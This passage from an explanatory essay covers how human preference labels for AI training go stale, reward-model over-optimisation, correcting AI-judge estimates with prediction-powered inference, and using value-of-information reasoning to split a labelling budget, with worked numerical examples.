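Old labels on the same task avoid the problem of language, but the model has changed since people made them. While training *Llama 2*, Meta found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model starts producing new kinds of answers. Before each new round of training, Meta gathered some human comparisons on the latest model's answers. It collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and held out 1,000 from each batch to test the reward models.

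Nie and colleagues measured the effect more directly. They trained a series of reward models, each on all the labels collected so far, and tested every one on four batches from late 2024. These are the results for comparisons in stored conversations:

| Latest labels used in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
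| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy fell about 15 points within a month. On later batches where reviewers chatted with the characters live, its accuracy was 50% to 51%, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy on stored conversations then stayed roughly level from October to December, which suggests that each batch had its own peculiarities and that age alone wasn't the problem.

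The old labels still had some value. Adding new batches didn't make the reward models worse on earlier batches, and Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping the reviewers' guidelines almost unchanged. If the guidelines change, old and new labels contradict each other. For example, if the invented developer shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, every old label that approved a promise of a 30-day refund period becomes wrong.

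Prompts also become outdated. Nie and colleagues trained one version of a model on prompts from recent conversations and another on prompts from the time of earlier models, then tested both with real users. The recent prompts led to 10.6% higher engagement depth, Meta's measure of how much people use the characters once they start.

### Training towards the reward model's mistakes

Labels would become outdated even if users and guidelines stayed the same, because training shifts the model's outputs toward answers the reward model scores highly. The reward model overrates some of these answers, and they become more common as training continues, so its errors matter more. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

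Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled pairs of answers with the gold model, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

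They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Let d be its square root. When the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best, the gold score follows

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

where α reflects how useful the reward model is at first and β how quickly its mistakes take over. The score peaks at d = α / 2β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Picking the best of about six answers improves the gold score by 0.8, and picking the best of about 1,400 improves it by 1.25, which is the peak. Picking the best of about 570,000 gives only 1.05, because by then the reward model is mostly finding answers it overrates. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

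For reinforcement learning, the formula is

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model partway through should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of training into k equal rounds, with fresh labels before each, raises the final score by βd log k. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from ten to twenty. This suggests that a few refreshes help much more than none, but a small developer may not need weekly labelling. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues hadn't tested.

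A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this discourages the model from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early.

Collecting more labels on the original model's answers is a slow way to solve the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

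√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the developer lets the model move, measured by KL divergence. Once labels are the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases the improvement by only about 12%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

Gao and colleagues' reward models did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so we shouldn't conclude that a tiny fresh batch can replace a large old one. Both experiments also used a reward model in place of human reviewers, so they leave out any mistakes people make.

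### What old comparisons can still teach

Whether old labels help depends partly on how the developer trains with them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers without a reward model, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used all its past comparisons to train the reward model but only the latest batches for DPO.

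*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Amazon, which had human corrections of an older system's translations. Each correction was still better than the translation it replaced, but Amazon's new model already translated better than most of the corrected versions, so they were no longer good examples for it to follow. Training the new model on 24,000 English-to-Hindi corrections with ordinary DPO produced no improvement.

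The researchers then designed a training method for old labels. It tends to make both old translations less likely, but reduces the worse one more, so the model learns from the difference without copying either. It also penalizes the new model if its own original translation becomes less likely, and limits how much the model can change at each word or part of a word. Each of these three changes alone had almost no effect, but together they raised the share of Hindi translations that passed every quality check by 14.9 points according to an AI judge and 13.8 points according to professional translators.

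Most of the improvement was in style and fluency, where the new model was still weak and the researchers had selected corrections. The share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the AI judge and 3.5 according to the translators. Losing that much accuracy for better style and fluency might be acceptable for product descriptions, but I wouldn't accept it for medical answers. On Turkish, where the researchers used fewer corrections and didn't select them, the overall improvement was 4.6 points.

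Studies that compare a model's own answers with answers from other models support the same conclusion. Even when the other models' answers are recent, labels on them have the same problem as labels from an earlier model, because they cover outputs the current model wouldn't produce. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that labels on the model's own answers help most in maths and coding, while labels on other models' answers help more in open-ended work such as creative writing. Mixing the two worked better than using either alone. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that answers from other models are more useful early in preference training than later, though the timing differs between models. Llama-3 had already reached the later stage in every test, while Phi-2, a smaller model, never reached it.

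The invented developer can probably still use old comparisons to teach a new model the tone of support replies. It should spend more on fresh labels for code and for whatever its current model still gets wrong.

### How to tell when labels have expired

The most direct way to test whether old labels still hold is to have reviewers label a new pilot sample of current outputs. Suppose a reward model agreed with reviewers on 75% of comparisons when it was new and agrees on 60% of 100 new comparisons. The standard error is about 5 points, so a 15-point drop is very unlikely to be chance. A drop to 70% could be chance, and the developer would need more labels to find out. With three reviewers for each comparison, this test costs about $300 on the support task at $1 a label, and $6,600 on the medical task at $22 a label.

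Paying several reviewers to judge each test pair is worth the money here. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons that three people had judged. Training raised one model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed. When they tested against one randomly chosen reviewer per pair, accuracy stayed at 59.0%, which hid the improvement and could hide a real decline just as easily.

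Agreement can also fall because the answers have become more alike. Meta's safety reward model for Llama 2 was right on 94.3% of pairs with a large difference in quality but only 55.3% of pairs with a negligible one. If the new model writes two good answers to most prompts, reviewers and the reward model will disagree more often even though the old labels are still sound. The developer should ask reviewers to rate how large the difference is, and compare the reward model's old and new accuracy on pairs with similar rated differences.

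If agreement has fallen, the developer can find out why by having current reviewers rejudge about 50 old outputs. If their verdicts differ from the old ones, the standard has changed, and the developer needs to correct or discard the old labels. If the verdicts match, the old labels are still right but don't cover what the model produces now, so the developer should keep them and add new ones.

Some checks need no human labels. The developer can compare old and new outputs on length, formatting and common phrases, or train a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the old labels probably cover the new outputs well. If it is right 95% of the time, the outputs have changed, but the change could be harmless, such as a new greeting. The developer should use this result to decide when to collect fresh labels, not to discard the old ones.

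A very high score from the reward model can also be a warning. Before Meta released the twelfth version of its chat characters, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's answers higher 70.7% of the time, when 50% to 65% was normal. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, scored them higher 43.7% of the time. Meta released the version anyway, and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. It now aims for about 60%, treats anything above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation, and checks whether the two reward models give conflicting results. Those limits come from one product and a handful of releases, so another developer would have to find its own.

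How long a label lasts depends on what could make it wrong. The table lists kinds of labels roughly from longest-lasting to shortest, an order inferred from what each kind depends on.

| Kind of label | What usually makes it expire |
|---|---|
| Checked answer to a maths problem | Someone finds a mistake in it |
| Verdict on what a piece of code does | The required behaviour changes |
| Medical statement marked right or wrong | Medical guidance changes |
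| Choice between two clearly different answers | The guidelines change, or the model outgrows both answers |
| Verdict under a safety or refund policy | The policy changes |
| Rating of tone or style | Users' tastes or the model's habits change |
| Pass or fail stored without the output | The developer replaces the model |

The developer can keep most labels useful for longer by storing each one with the full output, the guidelines in force and the reviewer's reason. If a pharmacist fails a reply about ibuprofen and writes "no kidney warning", the developer can search next year's replies for the same omission.

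The developer needs fresh labels to estimate how often the current model fails, even if the old labels are still correct. The exception is when the current model gives exactly the same reply as the earlier one to the same question under the same guidelines.

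## How many human labels one task needs

The number of fresh human labels a task needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. If people pass a share b of n randomly chosen outputs, the standard error of that share is

√(b(1 − b) / n)

Suppose a developer will release a model only if at least 75% of its outputs on a task are correct. People label 200 outputs and judge 80% of them correct. The standard error is about 2.8 points, so the 95% range runs from 74.5% to 85.5%, and the developer can't be sure that the model meets the 75% threshold. Halving the standard error would take 800 labels. The developer may be able to get a more precise estimate from the 200 labels it has by combining them with cheap labels from an AI judge.

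### Correcting the judge's average

A judge can grade 20,000 outputs for little money, but its average is usually wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the pass rate that a judge will report:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here θ is the true pass rate, q₁ is the share of good outputs the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of faulty outputs it fails. Suppose θ is 80%, q₁ is 98% and q₀ is 68%. The judge then disagrees with people on 8% of outputs, and the pass rate it gives is 84.8%. Having it grade more outputs would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

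The size of the error can also differ between models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge with 92% agreement could overrate one model by up to 8 points and underrate another by up to 8. Without more information, the developer couldn't safely use the judge's raw labels to rank two models less than 16 points apart.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that builds on older methods from survey sampling. The developer averages the judge's labels over N outputs. It then takes n other outputs that both people and the judge have labelled, and uses them to measure how far off the judge is:

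estimate = average judge label (N outputs) + average of (human label − judge label) (n outputs)

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose the judge passes 84.8% of 20,000 outputs. On the 200 outputs that people also labeled, people pass 160 and the judge passes 169, so the judge's pass rate is 4.5 points too high there. The corrected estimate is 84.8 − 4.5 = 80.3%.

The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts:

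Var(judge label) / N + Var(human label − judge label) / n

The first part almost disappears when the judge grades many outputs. The second depends on how much the differences vary from one output to the next. Take a judge that disagrees with people on 8% of outputs, half of them in each direction. The difference is +1 on 4% of outputs, −1 on another 4% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.08. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is then

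√(0.16 / 20,000 + 0.08 / 200) = 0.020

or 2.0 points instead of 2.8. With people alone, the developer would have needed about 390 labels for the same precision. If the estimate is again 80%, the 95% range is now 76% to 84%, and the model clears the bar. The generous judge described earlier would do about as well, because the correction removes its leaning.

The method works with any judge, however bad, but the human labels must meet the same conditions as a pilot sample. The developer must draw the labeled outputs at random from the same kind of outputs the judge grades, and must not have used their labels to tune the judge, or the correction will be too small.

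In tests on scientific data, Angelopoulos and colleagues counted how many human or other trusted labels they needed to reach a conclusion. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labels with a model's predictions and 449 without. The reduction was much smaller for a question about gene expression, from 900 labels to 764. Ranges built from the predictions alone missed the true value in every test.

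### Deciding how much weight the judge gets

The correction can also make an estimate worse. If the judge's labels have little to do with people's, the differences between them vary more than the human labels do, and subtracting the judge's labels adds noise. The solution is to multiply the judge's labels by a weight, λ, in both parts of the estimate. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The best weight, as Dorner and colleagues write it, is

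λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge))

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely the two kinds of label move together. In the example λ is about 0.74, and using it makes the 200 human labels worth about 450 instead of 390. The variance then becomes

σ²(1 − ρ²) / n + σ²ρ² / M

where σ² is the variance of the human labels, ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels, and M is the total number of outputs the judge grades, including the n that people label too. Apart from a small error in estimating the weight, this is never worse than using the human labels alone.

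The plain correction can produce a larger error than using human labels alone. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) used labels from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to estimate how the rate of hate speech differs between websites. With 300 human-labelled comments, the plain correction gave a typical error of 5.7 to 6.3 points, depending on the model, compared with 5.2 points for the same human labels without any AI labels.

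Wang and Li also reduced the error after correction by keeping the probability each model gave to each category, instead of only its top choice. The error fell by 3.4% to 20.8% across nine combinations of model and dataset. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, that is roughly like having 7% to 59% more human labels. To do the same, the developer only has to ask its judge how likely a reply is to be faulty and store the answer.

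### Why the saving is often no more than half

Dorner and colleagues prove that no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the model is correct. This holds even if the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs.

The correlation ρ sets the limit, because even with unlimited judge labels, the best correction multiplies the value of the human labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²). Doubling their value therefore requires a ρ² of one half. A simple count helps explain why a judge like this can't double it. Suppose the model gives 5 faulty answers in 100, and the judge makes at least 5 mistakes. If it misses all 5 faults, its labels are useless. Each fault it catches means one fewer missed fault, so to still make at least 5 mistakes, it must also fail at least one good answer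 for each catch. At least half of its fails are therefore false alarms. The best such judge catches all 5 faults and wrongly fails 5 good answers, which gives a ρ² of 0.47 and makes 200 human labels worth about 380.

The limit doesn't apply to the earlier example, because the judge agrees with people on 92% of outputs and the model gets only 80% right. There ρ² is 0.56, and unlimited judge labels would multiply the value of the human labels by 2.3. But suppose the developer improves the model until it gets 95% right, while the judge still disagrees with people on 8% of outputs, half in each direction. The judge now makes more mistakes than the model, and even with the best weight, unlimited judge labels would make 200 human labels worth only about 205. With the plain correction, they would be worth about 118.

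A company testing its newest model is likely to be in this position, since it may have no judge better than the model itself. Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the savings in human labels were often well below half. When the judge gave yes-or-no labels, the savings exceeded half only when the leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When the judge gave probabilities instead, the savings also slightly exceeded half for one stronger model.

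The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task, when the developer has plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or when a strong model grades a small, cheap one. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it grades, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could multiply it by at most four.

The table uses pilot results for three of the invented developer's tasks. It gives the number of human labels needed to estimate each task's failure rate within a chosen margin 95% of the time, assuming that the pilot rates are exact and judge labels are almost free.

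| | Support | Medical | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs in the pilot | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Judge's mistakes for each fault by the model | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Margin wanted | ±1 point | ±0.5 points | ±1 point |
| Labels needed with people alone | 1,800 | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| Labels needed with the judge | 600 | 1,000 | 750 |

On the medical task, the judge would cut the cost from about $66,000 to $22,500 at $22 a label. However, the medical pilot contained only six faults, too few to rule out that the judge misses a third of all faults. At that miss rate, the developer would need about 1,900 labels. The developer should recalculate the number needed as labels come in instead of fixing it after the pilot.

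### Splitting the money between people and the judge

Judge labels also cost money, so the developer has to decide how many human labels and how many judge labels to buy. Let c_h be the price of a human label and c_j the price of a judge label. The total cost of n human labels and M judge labels is c_h × n + c_j × M.

Moving a dollar from the judge to people buys 1/c_h more human labels, which reduces the first part of the variance by about σ²(1 − ρ²) / (c_h n²). It also removes 1/c_j judge labels, which increases the second part by about σ²ρ² / (c_j M²). The developer should keep moving money until these two amounts are equal:

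(1 − ρ²) / (c_h n²) = ρ² / (c_j M²)

Solving for the share of graded outputs that people should also label gives the square-root rule:

n / M = √( (1 − ρ²) / ρ² × c_j / c_h )

Suppose a human label costs $1, a judge label costs 1 cent, and ρ² is 0.56 as before. People should label about 9% of the outputs the judge grades. With $1,000, the developer would buy about 900 human labels and 10,200 judge labels, for a standard error of 0.93 points. Spending half the money on each kind of label would give 1.19 points, and spending it all on human labels would give 1.26. The best share depends on the square root of the price ratio, so if human labels became four times as expensive, the share would only halve.

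At the best split between human and judge labels, each kind's share of the variance equals its share of the spending. If human labels account for 40% of the spending but having too few of them causes 80% of the variance, the developer should buy more human labels and fewer judge labels.

### Was 5% enough?

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) recommends a similar square-root rule, and its main experiment is a good case to try it on. Five chatbot setups answered 4,961 prompts, and a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every answer. GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, supplied labels in place of people. The experiment shows how well a cheaper model can predict a more expensive one's labels, but human labels could be harder to predict.

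The researchers used the answers with both scores to learn which GPT-5 score usually goes with each cheap score. They used that pattern to convert the other cheap scores, then corrected the average error that remained. With about 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 labels on 5% of the items, the method ordered 99% of pairs of setups correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 for everything. Across all the sample sizes and label shares they tried, it ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

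The raw scores already put 91% of pairs in the right order, so correcting them improved the ranking only a little. But the correction was essential for measuring how good each setup was. The 95% ranges from raw scores never contained the true value in 50 runs, while the corrected ranges contained it about 95% of the time.

In a version with 1,000 prompts and 5% labelled, about 90% of the variance came from having too few expensive labels. Yet those labels took up only 44% of the spending, since each dollar spent on cheap scores went with 5% × 16 = 80 cents on expensive ones. The best share was therefore higher:

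√(0.05 × 0.9 / 0.1 × 1/16) = 0.17

For the same money, labelling 17% of about half as many prompts would have reduced the standard error by about 13%. The original split was far from the best one but didn't waste much. The 17% is rough, because Landesberg and Narayan elsewhere say only that the shortage of expensive labels caused "over 50%" of the variance at a 5% share. If the shortage caused exactly 50%, the best share would have been about 6%.

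The method saves more if the developer can use the same conversion for several models. In the experiment, the conversion carried over to three other setups but failed on one designed to give unhelpful answers, which it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers recommend checking each new model or time period with 50 to 200 expensive labels. If the developer already trusts the judge, that may be enough to show whether the conversion still holds.

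Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with an older one, which corrects a pass rate using the judge's known sensitivity and specificity. Their method's ranges were about nine times narrower on one set of answer pairs. The older method divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only about 0.4 there, so small errors in those rates became large errors in the result. The older method did better when the labelled sample had a different proportion of good answers from the full set, because their method then became biased. A developer that can't draw its human-labelled sample at random may therefore do better with the older method.

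### Several sources at different prices

A developer can often choose between a strong judge and a cheap one, or use both. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend the correction to any number of sources. One version is a chain in which each source corrects the cheaper one after it:

average of (human − λ × strong judge) on a few outputs
+ average of (λ × strong judge − λ′ × cheap judge) on more outputs
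+ average of (λ′ × cheap judge) on the most outputs

The judges' labels cancel out on average, leaving an unbiased estimate of the human average. The full method, MultiPPI, also considers other combinations, such as pairing people directly with the cheap judge. It calculates how many outputs to label with each combination and what weights to use. Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that MultiPPI has the lowest possible worst-case error for the budget if the developer knows how strongly the sources' labels vary together. In practice, the developer estimates this from a pilot or older labels.

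The next table uses the same task with an 80% pass rate and invented prices. A human label costs $5. A strong judge costs 10 cents per label and agrees with people on 92% of outputs. A weaker judge costs 0.1 cents and agrees on 85%. Neither judge is biased towards passing or failing. Each row gives the cheapest way to match the precision of 1,000 human labels.

| Sources | Human labels | Strong judge | Cheap judge | Cost |
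|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | $5,000 |
| People and cheap judge | 724 | 0 | 32,100 | $3,650 |
| People and strong judge | 508 | 4,070 | 0 | $2,950 |
| All three | 492 | 2,790 | 27,900 | $2,770 |

The strong judge saves a lot here, but adding the cheap one saves only another 6%, which might not be worth the trouble of running it.

In Cowen-Breen and colleagues' experiments, the method relied mostly on cheap judges when the budget was small and added better ones as the budget grew. The invented prices show a possible reason. Suppose the developer already has 500 human labels and $60 to spend on judging. The strong judge can grade only 600 outputs, barely more than people have labelled, so it makes the 500 human labels worth only about 550. The cheap judge can grade 60,000 and makes them worth about 690. With $400, the strong judge makes them worth about 980, and the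 cheap one still only about 700.

The cheaper source can also be a person. The developer could have reviewers without medical training grade many replies and use a few pharmacists' labels to correct their grades. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies here too, so if the reviewers make more mistakes than the model, the reviewers' grades can at most halve the number of pharmacists' labels needed.

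Another option is to ask an easier question. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a content moderator who can either investigate a post fully or quickly choose which of two AI risk assessments looks closer to the truth. A developer always needs some full investigations, because with quick choices alone the estimate can settle on the wrong answer, however many the developer buys. Whether the quick choices are worth adding depends on how much they reveal for their price. The paper's method did well in a test on the politeness of online requests, but the researchers derived the quick choices from existing human scores, whereas real moderators in a hurry would sometimes choose wrongly.

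### Second opinions or new outputs

Human reviewers make mistakes, so the developer also has to decide whether to pay for a second label on an output or a first label on a new one. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, consider classifiers that sort items into two groups, such as safe and unsafe. They prove that to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate, it is better to collect one label each on more items than several labels each on fewer.

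Suppose two classifiers disagree on many items, and the better one is right on 60% of those. Reviewers are right 90% of the time, and the developer can afford 300 labels.

- One label on each of 300 items favours the better classifier 58% of the time. The developer picks the wrong classifier with a probability of about 0.25%.
- Three labels on each of 100 items, decided by majority, favour it 59.4% of the time. The probability of picking the wrong one is about 2.7%.

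The majority vote makes each verdict more reliable, but not by enough to make up for having a third as many items.

This result depends on the reviewers' mistakes affecting both classifiers equally. It doesn't apply to measuring how often a model fails, especially when faults are rare. In the earlier pilot example, a single pharmacist marked about 38 of 1,000 medical replies as faulty when only 20 were. Reading more replies wouldn't bring the measured 3.8% closer to the true 2%, but a majority vote of three pharmacists would give about 2.1% if their mistakes are independent.

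The developer can get most of this benefit with roughly 1,075 labels instead of 3,000. Two more pharmacists read only the 38 replies that the first one failed, and the developer keeps a fail if at least one of them agrees. The measured rate is then about 1.9%. This removes almost all the false alarms, but it doesn't find faults that the first pharmacist missed. If the pharmacists missed more faults, the developer would also need second opinions on a random sample of the passes.

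### Quantity and quality in training labels

When the developer is training a model, it needs labels that teach the model to make the right judgments, even if they don't give an accurate average. A large language model may already have much of that ability. Earlier research found that large models trained on poor labels often still tend towards correct answers. Cheap labels can therefore be more useful for training than their error rate suggests.

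Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, reliable ones. They trained language models on text questions with two possible answers. In some cases it was best to buy many cheap labels, and in others a few expensive ones. In intermediate cases, a mixture reached higher accuracy at a lower cost than either kind alone. At a fixed labelling budget, adding a few worked examples to the model's prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, because it helped the model use what it had already learned.

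Their tasks were much simpler than judging a medical reply, so the hypothetical developer can't assume that a mixture will be best for its reward model. It could run a small trial with three sets of labels, each costing $10,000: 2,000 from pharmacists at $5 each, 10,000 from reviewers without medical training at $1 each, and a mixture of 1,000 from pharmacists and 5,000 from the other reviewers. It could train a small reward model on each set and test all three on a separate sample of pharmacists' labels. Testing them on the other reviewers' labels would be misleading, because a reward model that had learned to overlook missing kidney warnings would score well.

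## Dividing a fixed budget among tasks

The hypothetical developer needs about 600 human labels on support, 1,000 on medical answers and 750 on code to reach the precision it wants, even when it also uses its AI judge. If it can't afford them all, it has to compare how much the labels on each task would save by changing a decision, then choose which tasks get fewer labels than they need.

### What evidence is worth

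The decision theorist Ronald Howard explained how to put a price on evidence in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He began with clairvoyance, in which the decision-maker learns the truth before choosing. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most that clairvoyance could be worth. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard definition in terms of benefits. In terms of costs, it is

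EVPI = min_a E[C_a] − E[min_a C_a]

Here C_a is the cost of action a, and E averages over everything that might be true. The first term is the expected cost of the best choice the developer can make now. The second term is the expected cost if the developer learns the truth first and then picks the action with the lowest cost.

Labels rarely reveal the whole truth. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is what a particular sample is worth, given that its results can mislead:

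EVSI = min_a E[C_a] − E[min_a E[C_a | results]]

The developer should buy the sample only if its expected value of sample information (EVSI) is higher than its price. A sample can't be worth more than perfect information, so *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as an upper limit. If perfect information would save $5,000, a $10,000 pilot isn't worth buying, and the developer needn't calculate its EVSI.

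Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that evidence can't have a negative value for someone who uses it well, because that person can always ignore it. But people often use it badly. In their model, a person who doesn't realise that an AI's advice rests partly on facts they already know counts those facts twice, and can make a worse decision than they would have without the advice.

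### A pilot worth buying

Suppose the hypothetical developer is about to replace its medical model. Before the release, it grades 500 of the new model's replies, using either people or its AI judge. The pilot tested the judge on the old model's replies, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance the judge is unreliable on the new ones. If it relies on an unreliable judge, it will release a faulty model and lose $400,000 before it finds out.

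Each human label costs $100, which pays for three pharmacists at $22 each and a senior pharmacist to settle disagreements. Human labels for all 500 replies therefore cost $50,000. For simplicity, we assume that human labels prevent the whole loss and that the judge's labels are free.

Relying on the judge loses 20% × $400,000 = $80,000 on average, so without more evidence the developer should pay $50,000 for human judgments. If the developer knew whether the judge was reliable, it would pay for human judgments only in the 20% of cases where the judge wasn't, at an average cost of $10,000. Perfect information is therefore worth $50,000 − $10,000 = $40,000.

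Now suppose the developer can first buy a 100-label pilot that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the judge is reliable.

| The judge is | Pilot result | Probability | Who labels the 500 replies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | Warning | 18% | People | $50,000 |
| Unreliable | All clear | 2% | Judge | $400,000 |
| Reliable | Warning | 8% | People | $50,000 |
| Reliable | All clear | 72% | Judge | $0 |

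The expected cost is $9,000 + $8,000 + $4,000 = $21,000, which is $29,000 less than the $50,000 the developer would otherwise pay. The pilot costs $10,000, so buying it saves the developer $19,000 on average.

The pilot is valuable because the developer acts on its result. After a warning, the chance that the judge is unreliable rises to 69%, and the developer pays for human judgments. After an all-clear, the chance falls to 2.7%, and relying on the judge loses about $10,800 on average, much less than human judgments would cost. If the pilot were right less than about 73% of the time, it would be worth less than it costs.

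### A pilot worth nothing

The judge is more likely to be unreliable on the new support model (a 40% chance), but only $20,000 is at stake. Support replies cover so many products and policies that the release test needs 12,500 of them. A human label costs $4, for three reviewers at $1 each and a fourth to settle disagreements, so labeling the whole test by hand would again cost $50,000.

Relying on the judge loses $8,000 on average. Even if the developer knew that the judge was unreliable, it would accept a $20,000 loss rather than spend $50,000 to prevent it. No finding would change its choice, so neither a pilot nor perfect information is worth anything.

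The answer would change if a test of 500 replies were enough, because people could label those for $2,000, less than the $8,000 the developer expects to lose by relying on the judge. Perfect information would be worth $1,200, and a 100-label pilot that is right 90% of the time would be worth $360. Since the pilot would cost $400, the developer should skip it and have people label the test.

Evidence also has no value if nobody acts on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose evaluations produced findings every two weeks while it changed its production system only three times. This suggests that the company needed fixes more than it needed new findings, though it may have been saving its changes for a few large releases. If the invented developer has a similar backlog, it may gain more by paying engineers to fix known faults than by paying reviewers to find new ones.

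### Choosing one label at a time

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same reasoning to individual labels for training a classifier. They tried to minimise

total cost = J_L + J_U + ΣC_i

where J_L is the expected cost of the classifier's mistakes on labelled items, J_U is the expected cost of its mistakes on unlabelled items, and ΣC_i is the price of all the labels bought so far. The classifier gives each unlabelled item a probability p_i of belonging to one of two classes. If the two kinds of mistake cost R₁₂ and R₂₁, then

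J_U ≈ Σ (R₁₂ + R₂₁) × p_i × (1 − p_i)

If either mistake costs $10, an item with a 50% probability adds $5 to the total, and one with a 95% probability adds 95 cents.

To value a label before buying it, the researchers updated the classifier as if the item belonged to one class, then as if it belonged to the other. They averaged the two resulting costs according to how likely each class was. The value of the label is

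VOI(j) = cost of mistakes now − expected cost of mistakes with label j − C_j

They bought the label with the highest value, updated the classifier and repeated the process. The calculation also gives a stopping point, when the best remaining label has a negative value.

The test used 207 voice messages that one person received over eight months. Labelling cost one cent per second of audio, and each mistake cost $10. The classifier began with one labelled message from each class, and the method chose 20 more to label. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

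| What the classifier had to tell | Accuracy, labels chosen by value | Accuracy, labels chosen at random | Total cost, chosen by value | Total cost, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the caller was personally close | 72.9% | 67.8% | $519 | $635 |
| Whether the call came from a mobile phone | 66.9% | 63.0% | $632 | $728 |
| Whether the message was urgent | 53.2% | 53.2% | $900 | $913 |

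On the first task, the method saved about $117. Judging by the accuracy figures, about $94 of this came from fewer mistakes, and the rest probably came from choosing shorter messages, which were cheaper to label. On urgency, there was no significant difference. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that the recorded features, such as pitch and pauses, didn't separate urgent messages from the rest. Mistakes about urgency cost as much as any others, but the classifier couldn't learn much about urgency from people's labels. The test was small and used only one person's voicemail, so the size of the savings is weak evidence of what the method would save on other tasks.

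### Why one label can seem worthless

Kapoor and colleagues warn that their rule accounts for only the next label, so it can stop when buying several more would still reduce the total cost. The hypothetical developer's medical pilot shows how serious this error can be.

Suppose a reliable judge disagrees with the pharmacists on 3% of replies and an unreliable one on 9%. The developer should rely on the judge only if the chance that it is unreliable is below 12.5% ($50,000 / $400,000). That chance starts at 20%. It falls to 19% after one label on which the judge and the pharmacists agree, and rises to 43% after one on which they disagree. The developer would pay for human judgments in either case, so a single label is worth nothing. The developer would need nine agreements in a row to switch to the judge.

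| Labels in the pilot | Value | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| 10 | $2,200 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| 50 | $21,200 | $5,000 | $16,200 |
| 100 | $29,500 | $10,000 | $19,500 |
| 200 | $36,600 | $20,000 | $16,600 |

A developer who considers only the next label at each step would buy none and miss a gain of more than $19,000. The developer should instead compare batches of different sizes. The best size here is about 100 labels.

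Two pieces of evidence can also be worth more together than separately. In a puzzle from *Choosing What to Observe* (2026), one reading, called the selector, indicates which of two others matters. The selector is a poor choice for someone who can take only one reading, but the best first choice for someone who can take two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with it in 19 of 20 trials under both budgets, so it didn't adapt its plan to the budget.

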